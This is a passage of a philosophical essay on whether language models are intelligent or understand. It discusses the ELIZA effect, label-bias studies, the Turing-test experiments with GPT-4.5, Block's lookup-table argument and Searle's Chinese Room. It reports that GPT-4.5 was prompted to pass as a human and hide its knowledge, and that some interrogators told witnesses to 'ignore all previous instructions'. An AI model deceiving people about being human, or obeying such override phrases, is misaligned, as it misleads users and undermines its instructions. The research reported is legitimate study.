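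In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, a short commentary on the interviews, Downes (2026) finds that most of the experts treated human and machine intelligence as fundamentally different without explaining what makes them different. He suspects that they don't know. For example, if Bender says that people attach meaning to words and machines do not, she needs to explain how people do it. Downes thinks that the two kinds of intelligence are fundamentally the same. His complaint is fair even if he is wrong about that, because without such an explanation nobody can check whether a machine does what people do.

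### The ELIZA effect

Bender also told Undark that when people read a coherent text, they automatically assume that there are thoughts and intentions behind it. Joseph Weizenbaum found that even a simple chatbot, ELIZA, which he wrote in the 1960s, could prompt this assumption. Its best-known version played a psychotherapist. It searched the user's message for keywords and applied simple rules to produce a reply, so a remark about the user's mother might prompt a request to hear more about the family. Beyond such rules, the program had no information about mothers or families. In a passage quoted by Højer and colleagues, Weizenbaum wrote that people credited their conversational partner with "all sorts of background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability".

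*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines the ELIZA effect as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. People do something similar even when no language is involved. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers watched a film of triangles and a circle moving about, and described a chase, a fight and an escape.

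The ELIZA effect weakens the evidence that an impression of understanding provides. How strong that evidence is depends on a ratio:

P(impression | the system understands) / P(impression | it does not)

Suppose that a short chat gives people the impression of understanding with 90% of systems that understand and 60% of those that don't. The impression is then 1.5 times as likely with a system that understands, so someone who was 50% confident that a system understands should only move to 60%. If a longer and harder conversation lowers the 60% figure to 9%, the impression is 10 times as likely with a system that understands, and the same person should move to about 91%. ELIZA showed that a short, undemanding chat can fool people, but we can infer much less from it about a month of work on a difficult project.

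The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but can survive a long conversation with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that language models can become less accurate over long conversations, and that even consistent performance does not show that the impression is correct, since a better performance might simply produce a stronger illusion.

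A better performance might lead people to credit a program with too much understanding, but we would also expect it from a system that understood more. Calling someone's reaction to a language model an ELIZA effect doesn't settle which is happening, because the term assumes that the person has credited the program with too much. We can confirm this for ELIZA by reading its rules, but for a language model, researchers have to find out what the trained network does. Freire and colleagues accept that people who attribute mental abilities to AI are not necessarily mistaken.

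### The same words under another name

People can also underrate a machine because they know it is a machine. Haverals and Martin tested this in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took 30 of Queneau's versions in English translation and had GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, write its own version in each style. Then 556 people read pairs of passages, one by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose the one that better matched a named style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. One group saw no authors' names, another saw the correct names, and a third saw them swapped.

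Readers chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time when they saw no names, 47.8% when the labels were correct, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. The passages were the same in all three groups, so the labels alone account for the 13.7-point difference between the last two figures, or about one choice in seven. Knowing who wrote a passage should not affect whether it sounds Cockney. These readers therefore did not meet the condition that a judgement should stay the same when the system's identity is hidden, though most of their choices did not depend on the label.

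Using AI judges would not have removed the bias. Haverals and Martin gave the same task to 13 language models, which together chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. All 13 showed a stronger bias than the human readers. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed human attitudes toward machine creativity from their training data.

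The bias against machine writing is also persistent. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing after learning that a person or an AI model had produced it. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, telling people about the AI lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the text as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty between March 2023 and June 2024.

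This penalty isn't necessarily a mistake. It arose largely because people found the AI's writing less authentic, and a reader may reasonably enjoy a story about grief less after learning that its author never lost anyone. Similarly, *When AI Does the Work* (2026) reports that people in the United States and the Netherlands found an evaluation task less meaningful when they thought an AI rather than a human professional had written the health-campaign slogans they were judging. They could still have thought the slogans were good.

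Participants in these experiments were not asked whether the writer was intelligent or understood anything. The closest evidence comes from earlier studies that Haverals and Martin cite. Readers found the same metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. Readers also rated news and science articles as less competent when the articles were attributed to a machine. Finding a metaphor meaningful is close to thinking its author meant something by it, so labels probably affect judgements of understanding too. An experimenter could measure the size of this effect by showing people the same explanation of a contract under different names and asking whether the writer understood the contract.

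### Blind readings

Readers sometimes prefer a machine's writing when it isn't labelled, depending on who is reading and how the developers prepared the model. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three language models from 2024 got the same instructions. Then 28 graduates who had written the human excerpts and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one machine-made, without being told which was which. None of the graduates judged their own work.

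The results take the form of odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the probability that a reader chooses the machine's, then:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p]

A ratio of 1 means no preference. On writing quality, the trained readers' ratio was 0.13, so they chose the machine's excerpt only about a quarter of the time. General readers had a ratio of 1.82, so they chose it about 57% of the time. Anyone who let the average observer's impression decide would have to conclude that the machines wrote better, despite nearly all the expert evidence.

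Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of each of 30 authors and repeated the comparison. This time the trained readers chose the machine's excerpt 58% of the time for quality and 74% for closeness to the author's style. General readers chose it 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style. The trained readers changed their verdict when the writing changed, so they had not been committed to preferring human work.

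Trained readers agreed with one another much more than general readers did. Their chance-corrected agreement score (kappa) for writing quality was 0.41 in the first comparison and 0.67 in the second, while general readers scored only 0.08 and 0.12. General readers did prefer the machine overall, but that preference is almost no help in predicting which excerpt a particular reader would pick. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected such disagreement because tastes in literature differ widely.

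Readers may also have recognised machine writing even with the author's name hidden. Pangram, a program for detecting AI writing, identified 97% of the machine excerpts in the first comparison but only 3% of those in the second. In the first comparison, trained readers liked an excerpt less the more strongly Pangram marked it as machine-made. Perhaps they recognised the machine's style and rated the excerpt lower because a machine wrote it. Or they may simply have disliked bad writing, since that style included frequent clichés. Both explanations fit the change in their verdict after further training removed those stylistic habits.

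A good imitation of Han Kang does not show that a model understands grief, and it shows little else about the model's intelligence. But the results count against people who say they can tell from the prose alone that there is no mind behind it. If they judge by the quality of the writing, short excerpts by a 2024 model would often have led them to conclude that there was one.

### Moving the goalposts

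People often credit the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the quip that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described critics who greeted each new success by saying that it wasn't really thinking. Computer scientists call this the AI effect. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines it as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to decide that it doesn't once they succeed. The paper presents this underestimation of machines as the counterpart of the ELIZA effect, in which ELIZA's users overestimated them.

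If people move their standards only to keep machines out, their judgement fails two of the conditions for trusting recognition, because it doesn't stay the same for the same performance and no performance could prove it wrong. When the program AlphaGo was beating top Go players, two Stanford psychologists, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, became interested in whether people do this. People who discussed such milestones tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do. Santoro and Monin also called the reaction they studied the "AI effect", but they measured something different, namely which traits people consider essential to being human.

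*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes Santoro and Monin's experiments. They listed ten traits that people share with AI, such as using language, using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and having relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed that they saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the distinctive traits. About 800 others then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential. In a later experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

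Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the traits shared with AI, but people didn't. They report in an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that this held across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, who took part before ChatGPT made language models widely known. People who read about AI still considered logic as essential to being human as before. The results only weakly support the charge that people move the goalposts by no longer counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once machines have it. The closest thing to this in the experiments would have been a lower rating for logic. The participants also said nothing about what intelligence requires, and someone can decide that friendship matters more to being human than she had thought without changing her mind about whether a machine is intelligent.

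People's view of humanity can also shift in the other direction. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when AI systems show social and emotional skills, people attribute a more humanlike mind to them and then come to see other people as less human. The effect weakened when the systems also had abilities that humans lack. The experiments tested how people regard and treat others, such as employees, so they too are only indirect evidence about standards of intelligence.

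The best reply to the charge is that a test may turn out to have been poor. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do almost nothing else. People who then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence had learned that a program could play it well without general intelligence.

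*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes the same point about IQ tests, on which some AI systems have done well for decades. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a person sees a grid of patterns with one missing and chooses the piece that completes it. People who score well tend to be good at solving unfamiliar problems in general, but we can easily imagine a machine that solves every matrix and fails at everything else. The test is an evidential criterion that works for people because human abilities are correlated. One can reject it for machines without changing what one means by intelligence.

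This reply works best against a machine with one narrow skill. The imagined matrix-solver was unintelligent because it failed at everything else, so the reply is harder to use against a language model that can write a program, find a contradiction in a lease and prove a theorem. A critic can still argue that the model passes each test without intelligence, but she then has to explain how, as researchers did when they found BERT relying on words such as "not". It would also help to name a better test before the next model arrives. But in the survey by Højer and colleagues, 62% of researchers said that no existing test measured intelligence adequately, and only 37% supported tests of generalisation, the most popular option. People who never accepted a test can't be accused of abandoning it, but they also haven't said what would change their minds.

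A poor test can also make a machine look less capable than it is. Experimenters can test whether young chicks know that a hidden object still exists, because chicks become attached to an object soon after hatching and will go looking for it. An AI system does not form such attachments, so it could fail the same test even if it knew that hidden objects still exist.

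## Behaviour as the criterion, and the lookup-table objection

Most tests of AI systems, whether of conversation or mathematics, measure only what the system does. People who make behaviour the criterion of intelligence think that a machine is intelligent if it can do whatever an intelligent being can do, however it works inside. The best-known argument against this view describes an imaginary machine that converses perfectly by looking up every reply.

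### Turing's replacement question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think, then set the question aside because the answer depends on what "machine" and "think" mean. If ordinary usage settled those meanings, he wrote, an opinion poll could tell us whether machines think, which he found absurd. He asked instead whether a digital computer could do well in the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a hidden computer from a hidden person. He predicted that by the end of the century an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

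Turing thought that success in the game was sufficient but not necessary for crediting a machine with thinking. A man pretending to be a computer would soon give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in its own way but be bad at imitating people. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) points to Turing's comparison of the game with an oral examination, which can show whether a student really understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

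A replacement question is useful only if it is related to the original one. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, observes that nobody would accept a test of calculating square roots as a replacement for "Can machines think?" To explain why conversation is a better choice, we have to say how it relates to thinking. Being able to converse like a person may be part of what thinking is, or it may only be good evidence of thinking.

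### GPT-4.5 in the imitation game

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. No message could exceed 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies to imitate reading, thinking and typing. The final analysis covered 1,023 games.

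Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, each played under two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. The persona set also described a character to play, a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA and an older model, GPT-4o, for comparison. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

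| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who guessed at random would judge any machine to be the human half the time, so a score near 50% could mean either a good imitation or careless interrogators. ELIZA's score helps to rule out carelessness, because the same interrogators correctly identified the human in 77% of its games. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, but a perfect imitation would score 50%, so interrogators must have been responding to some difference between GPT-4.5 and real people and mistaking it for a sign of humanity.

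The same GPT-4.5 network did about twice as well with the persona as without it. Jones and Bergen see no point in asking whether the model or the people who wrote its instructions deserve the credit, since developers could train a model to behave the same way. That is fair if the question is whether GPT-4.5 can pass, but if the score is supposed to measure intelligence, it is a problem that instructions about slang and punctuation can double it. The persona also told the model to hide what it knew. This was good advice, because interrogators who judged a witness human for *not* knowing something were among those most often right.

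Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some said they could "just tell", and some chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems rather than intelligence directly. They add that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person to win a game. This argument would be more convincing if interrogators had asked both witnesses hard questions, because a person has little chance in five minutes of small talk to do anything that a good imitation can't.

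Rapaport borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Jones and Bergen's result is mostly about friendly conversation. The most accurate interrogators were the few who said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers, though in their experiment, knowing more about language models did not consistently help people choose correctly.

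### The case made in Nature

A machine could pass this test without being able to do much else. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, Nature, February 2026) therefore uses a wider range of evidence to argue that current language models have general intelligence. Its four authors, who work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at the University of California San Diego, start from an informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. The system must do well in many fields, but it doesn't have to be perfect or master every subject, because no individual person meets either demand. It also doesn't have to work as a human brain does, because that requirement would rule out other kinds of mind.

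Their argument for applying this definition to machines depends on how we judge one another. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that we don't "peer inside their heads to verify understanding" when we assess other people. We infer it from what people say and the problems they solve. This is inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. If a colleague answers unexpected questions about a contract, spots an error in it and drafts a better clause, the best explanation is usually that she understands contracts. Chen, Belkin and colleagues think the same reasoning should apply to a language model.

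Chen, Belkin and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first, the Turing-test tier, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert tier, requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman tier, includes revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and did not require the third because hardly any human reaches it.

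According to their article, language models had by February 2026 achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped leading mathematicians prove theorems, and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments then confirmed. According to Mukunda, the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced is at least close to the third tier. Anyone who cites a model's failure as a sign that AI lacks intelligence should therefore say which model failed and when. In the discussion on Daily Nous, David Duffy suggested that language models' weakness in spatial reasoning might be as temporary as chatbots' earlier inability to do arithmetic.

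### Replies to the Nature argument

Chen, Belkin and colleagues also answer the objection that language models have no bodies. They reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that they had defined general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, and then called it biased to include tasks that involve movement. Will Conner added that Hawking did have a body, and pursued goals of his own. Both criticisms show that the article moves between the idea of intelligence without human movement, which the alien illustrates well, and the idea of being able to do almost everything a human can, which it does not.

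*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article, similarly complains that Chen, Belkin and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Its larger objection is to the question they chose. People in the AI industry use "AGI" for various milestones, some of them commercial, so a model could have general intelligence in an ordinary sense without being what an investor means by AGI. Chen, Belkin and colleagues themselves warn against confusing intelligence with profitability.

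Conner also thought that the article dismissed the demand for independent goals too quickly. The article concedes that language models usually act only when a user gives them a task, but compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that answers accurately whenever asked and otherwise does nothing. Such an oracle would be very good at solving problems. Conner argues instead that general intelligence includes forming new goals in response to new situations and pursuing them flexibly. Observing what models do can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether choosing one's own goals is part of intelligence.

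Another objection is that models need far more examples than children do. Chen, Belkin and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. This reply works if intelligence means being able to solve problems now, but less well if it includes learning efficiently, as many definitions say it does. A new employee who needs ten thousand examples of every task may eventually do the old tasks perfectly, but she will be of little help with a new one. The relevant test for a trained model is how quickly it learns something new, which can't be determined from the amount of text it was trained on.

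Models sometimes hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, but the article notes that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. A commenter on Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her knowledge ends, while a model's errors are unpredictable. If that is true of a given model, it is a weakness, which researchers can measure by comparing the model's stated confidence with how often it is correct. But it would not show that the model lacks intelligence altogether, since some intelligent people are also poor judges of what they know.

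The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the comparison with people itself. When we infer that another person is intelligent, he wrote, we already know that a human brain produced what they said, and this is relevant evidence. A glance is enough to tell that a pear in a grocery shop grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people were making lifelike artificial pears. Similarly, because developers train language models on human writing, we would expect a model to sound human whether or not it understood anything.

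This is a good reason not to rely on a humanlike manner. It is a weaker reason to discount a proof of a previously unproved theorem, because there was no proof to imitate. Maudlin, however, would not accept any performance as enough by itself. He thinks a big enough lookup table could handle any task done through a keyboard, and that nobody would call the table intelligent.

### Block's machine

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched a lookup-table machine in 1956, and the philosopher Ned Block made it famous in 1981. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block asks us to imagine programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. They keep the ones in which the second speaker always says something sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with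 it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on for the rest of the hour.

In a simpler version, the programmers store a branching tree with only one reply to each possible remark at each point in the conversation. Either way, the machine never works out what to say, so if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance.

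Block directs the example against the view that intelligence, or at least the kind shown in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is this capacity, then anything that has the capacity is intelligent.
2. A lookup-table machine could have the capacity for conversations of any fixed length.
3. The lookup-table machine would not be intelligent.
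4. So intelligence is not this capacity.

The first premise follows from identifying intelligence with the capacity. The second depends on the number of possible conversations being finite, which it is because a keyboard has a limited number of characters and a judge can type only so many of them in an hour. Even if a person could carry on for longer than the machine's limit, people have limits too. As Block notes, no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years, and programmers could in principle extend the table to cover a lifetime.

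Block supports the third premise by describing how the machine works, and says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones's play looks brilliant until we learn how he does it. In both cases, the intelligence displayed is someone else's.

The machine would be no more intelligent if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers. Block concludes that the main trouble is that its internal processing is extremely simple. He admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing intelligence requires, but he doesn't have to, because we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as living without having a better one.

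In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) argues that the third premise is less obvious than it looks. Suppose cognitive scientists had a program that modelled a whole human mind. Another program could run this model through every possible hour-long conversation and store the replies, much as programmers speed up software by calculating results in advance. No person would have composed any of the replies. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the original program, so anyone who thinks the original had a mind should be willing to say the same of the table.

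He is right that the intelligence need not have been the programmers'. But speeding up a program this way moves the work earlier. If the model of a mind reasons about a lease to answer a question, it does so while the other program is building the table. When a judge later asks the question, the machine only looks up the result. A recording of a mathematician's lecture also preserves the results of her thinking, but it doesn't think when someone plays it. McDermott would say this comparison ignores how the whole table is organised, since a recording can't answer questions. The table can, but only because the model answered each of them earlier.

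### How big the table would be

Block estimates the number of possible hour-long conversations by starting from 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of about 20 words. If a conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Even a very short conversation needs an enormous table. English text carries about one bit of information per character, which means that each extra character roughly doubles the number of things a writer is likely to have written. If a judge sends n messages of c characters each, the tree version of the machine needs about

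2^(n × c)

replies, one for every likely series of messages. Suppose that the judge sends only four messages of 30 characters, about the length of "Where did you go to school, then?" That makes 2¹²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶ replies. If each reply also takes up 30 bits, the table needs 4 × 10³⁷ bits. At a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a density that Shieber treats as realistic, it would fill a space nearly twice the size of the Moon. A fifth question would multiply the table by about a billion, and it would then be larger than the Sun. If the judge used all 300 characters allowed in Jones and Bergen's experiment, four messages would require about 10³⁶¹ replies. These figures leave out judges who type nonsense to see what happens, so they are too low.

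Shieber turned the calculation round to find how long a conversation a physically possible table could cover. If the table can hold S bits and speech carries β bits per second, the longest conversation is

t = log₂(S) / β

At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, β is about 16.7 bits a second. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates that even a store the size of the universe, packed as densely as he could imagine, would run out after about 37 seconds of conversation. Because this limit grows only with the logarithm of the store's size, a universe ten times older, and therefore far larger, would add less than a second. The machine also has to fetch its replies, and no signal travels faster than light, so a reply stored in a distant galaxy would arrive too late. Allowing for this lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius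 of one mile and a realistic density would last less than six seconds.

### Can a compact system pass without intelligence?

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and therefore that passing a Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence, but he claims that the machine could not deceive a real judge. If the judge chooses questions freely, a table that covers only a tiny fraction of possible conversations will fail almost immediately. It might pass one test by luck, but it would hardly ever pass many. Shieber calculates that if a system can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it does so in more than three-quarters of k conversations chosen at random is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

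Block anticipated the objection that the machine would be too large to build. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to hold in every possible case. If intelligence were simply the capacity to converse sensibly, even an impossibly large machine with that capacity would count as intelligent. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that the whole table could fit inside a human head. Shieber replies that modern physics limits how much information a region can hold, however finely matter divides. Even if Shieber is right, Block's argument against the definition still works, because it doesn't depend on whether the machine could be built.

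A defender of behaviour could redefine intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This excludes the table, but Block rightly points out that it also gives up the original view, because the new condition is about what goes on inside the system. The concession makes little practical difference, though. A judge cannot see how a machine stores its replies, but if the machine still answers sensibly after the first minute, Shieber's calculation shows that it can't be using a complete table.

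Such a system must compute at least some of its answers, and the question is whether that amounts to intelligence. Some critics say the Chinese Room tempts us to imagine something as simple as a lookup table. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes a common reply to the thought experiment. The reply is that to explain how a small, efficient program could pass, we would have to suppose it has representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to conclude that a difference in efficiency can separate a mind from something mindless.

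The reply is useful even if efficiency isn't what makes a system intelligent. If a student can take only one page of notes into an exam and still answers hundreds of unexpected questions correctly, the small page isn't what makes her clever, but it shows that she didn't copy every answer from her notes. LLaMA 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. Log₂ of this number is about 43, so a lookup table of the same size could handle only about 43 characters from a judge, or one short question. LLaMA was therefore not looking up the whole conversation in a table during Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

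The calculation rules out a complete lookup table but not a mixture of memorised fragments and shallow rules, so a machine that passed the test might still have been doing something unimpressive. ELIZA is compact, and Block suggested combining its tricks with a small number of stored conversations to imitate people who ramble, lose interest or complain about the test. Such a machine could also imitate a bored teenager who answers in fewer than five words. These mixtures would do best at small talk. They would have much more trouble explaining how an altered clause in a lease changes the tenant's rights, then defending the explanation against objections and applying it to another clause that the judge has just made up.

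Block offered another counterexample to the amended definition. A computer could calculate the movements of every particle in your body and use the results to make a robot type exactly what you would have typed. It would not need an exponentially growing table, because it would solve the same equations over and over. Block suggested that such a machine would mimic your thinking by calculating the movements of particles, but would not itself be thinking, though he acknowledged that he had not fully argued for this. He made a similar suggestion about simulating a person's nervous system or psychology, but according to Shieber he later said that it went too far. Many people are sure that the lookup table, which reproduces none of the steps in a person's reasoning, is unintelligent, but are much less sure about these simulations, which would reproduce every step in some form.

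So behaviour can be very strong evidence of intelligence, even though intelligence does not consist in behaviour. The evidence is stronger when the behaviour rules out more of the other explanations. A few minutes of pleasant chat usually rule out ELIZA. A long and difficult examination rules out any lookup table that could exist, along with many simpler tricks. A proof that no human had found rules out the possibility that the system is repeating someone else's proof, as Jones repeats the grandmasters' moves, though we may still want to know how the system found it.

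Maudlin goes further, arguing that once we know something unintelligent could produce the right behaviour, its size is a separate matter. He takes language models as proof that such a thing needn't be larger than the universe. But they are proof only if they are unintelligent, and he and Chen, Belkin and colleagues disagree about whether they are. Block's example can't settle that disagreement, because a language model is not a lookup table of conversations.

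Block also didn't think that a system must work as we do to be intelligent. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, until psychologists discover that their minds process information quite differently from ours. He wrote that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this that they weren't intelligent. Someone who uses his argument against a language model therefore has to show that the model, like the lookup table, lacks some kind of processing that intelligence requires, not just that it differs from a person.

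## Substrate, or what the system is made of

Many people deny that a language model understands because it runs on silicon chips, whereas everything they are sure understands has a living brain. They think that the substrate, the material in which a system is realised, matters in itself. But "it's only silicon" can mean at least three things:

- Only living tissue can understand anything.
- Understanding depends on causal powers that brains have, and running a program does not supply them.
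- A computer can only simulate understanding, and a simulation of something is not the thing itself.

A person can hold one of these views without the others. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, defended the claims about causal powers and simulation, but he did not think that only living tissue like ours could understand. He wrote that Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff. He considered this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry other than chlorophyll's.

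### The Chinese Room

Searle aimed his argument at programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but most people would answer that he didn't. Schank's programs could give that answer too, because they contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understood the story.

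Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He used the rules to identify symbols by shape alone and to choose which ones to pass out in response to others. He did not know that the people outside called the batches a script, a story and questions, and called the symbols he passed out answers. They also gave him stories and questions in English. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers in both languages would look like a native speaker's, but he would understand only the English stories.

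The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program by following the rules.
3. Searle does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's argument applies equally to better programs than Schank's, because a person could in principle follow the rules of any program, including a language model. His explanation is that a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form) but no semantics (a connection between the symbols and what they stand for).

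Searle thought machines can obviously think, because we are machines that think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion, that programming a computer does not produce real understanding, from a broader one, that minds must result from biological processes. The steps above support only the narrow conclusion. Searle added that brains produce understanding, so anything else that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He rightly called this a trivial consequence. Willow bark relieves pain, so anything else that relieves pain must have the power to do so, but a chemist can't work out from this what else will, and paracetamol, which also does, is a quite different compound.

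Searle says the program lacks "intentionality", the property of being about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, an essay critical of Searle, points out that his original argument didn't rest on consciousness, although he later described it as an argument about consciousness too. The 1980 paper does mention consciousness in passing, contrary to what the essay says, but the room was meant to show a lack of understanding, whatever the man or the machine might feel.

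### The systems reply

Searle presented the argument to AI researchers and collected their replies. According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle responded by supposing that the man memorises the rules and symbols and does all the calculations in his head. The whole system is now inside the man, who still understands no Chinese. Searle inferred that the system doesn't understand it either, because it is just a part of him.

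The inference from what a man lacks to what a part of him lacks isn't valid in general. A woman's heart weighs about 300 grams, for example, but the woman weighs far more. A man who had memorised the program would also be very unlike anyone we have met. He could correctly answer a question in Chinese about whether the customer ate the hamburger, but if we asked him in English, he wouldn't know which customer we meant. Searle said that the Chinese part of him knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". This is true of what the man knows, but the question is whether the system he is running knows more.

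Searle also objected that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things, because we can describe digestion as information processing. He thought it was up to observers whether to treat food or Chinese symbols as information. But observers have less freedom than that. We can read a stomach's output as the right answer to a question about clause 19 of a lease only if we work out the answer ourselves and choose a code to match. By contrast, the room's answers are correct in Chinese, a code that a billion people already use.

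Searle was right that the systems reply gives no positive reason to think that the system understands, but it does show that we can't settle the matter by asking the man. Most of the Chinese room argument's appeal comes from how obvious it seems that nothing in the room understands. This impression is less reliable when we consider what running a modern program by hand would involve. LLaMA 3.1 405B needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 810 billion. At one operation a second, without sleep, the man would need over 25,000 years to produce one token. This doesn't make the thought experiment incoherent, but nobody has experience of such a system from which to judge what it could understand.

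### The robot and brain-simulator replies

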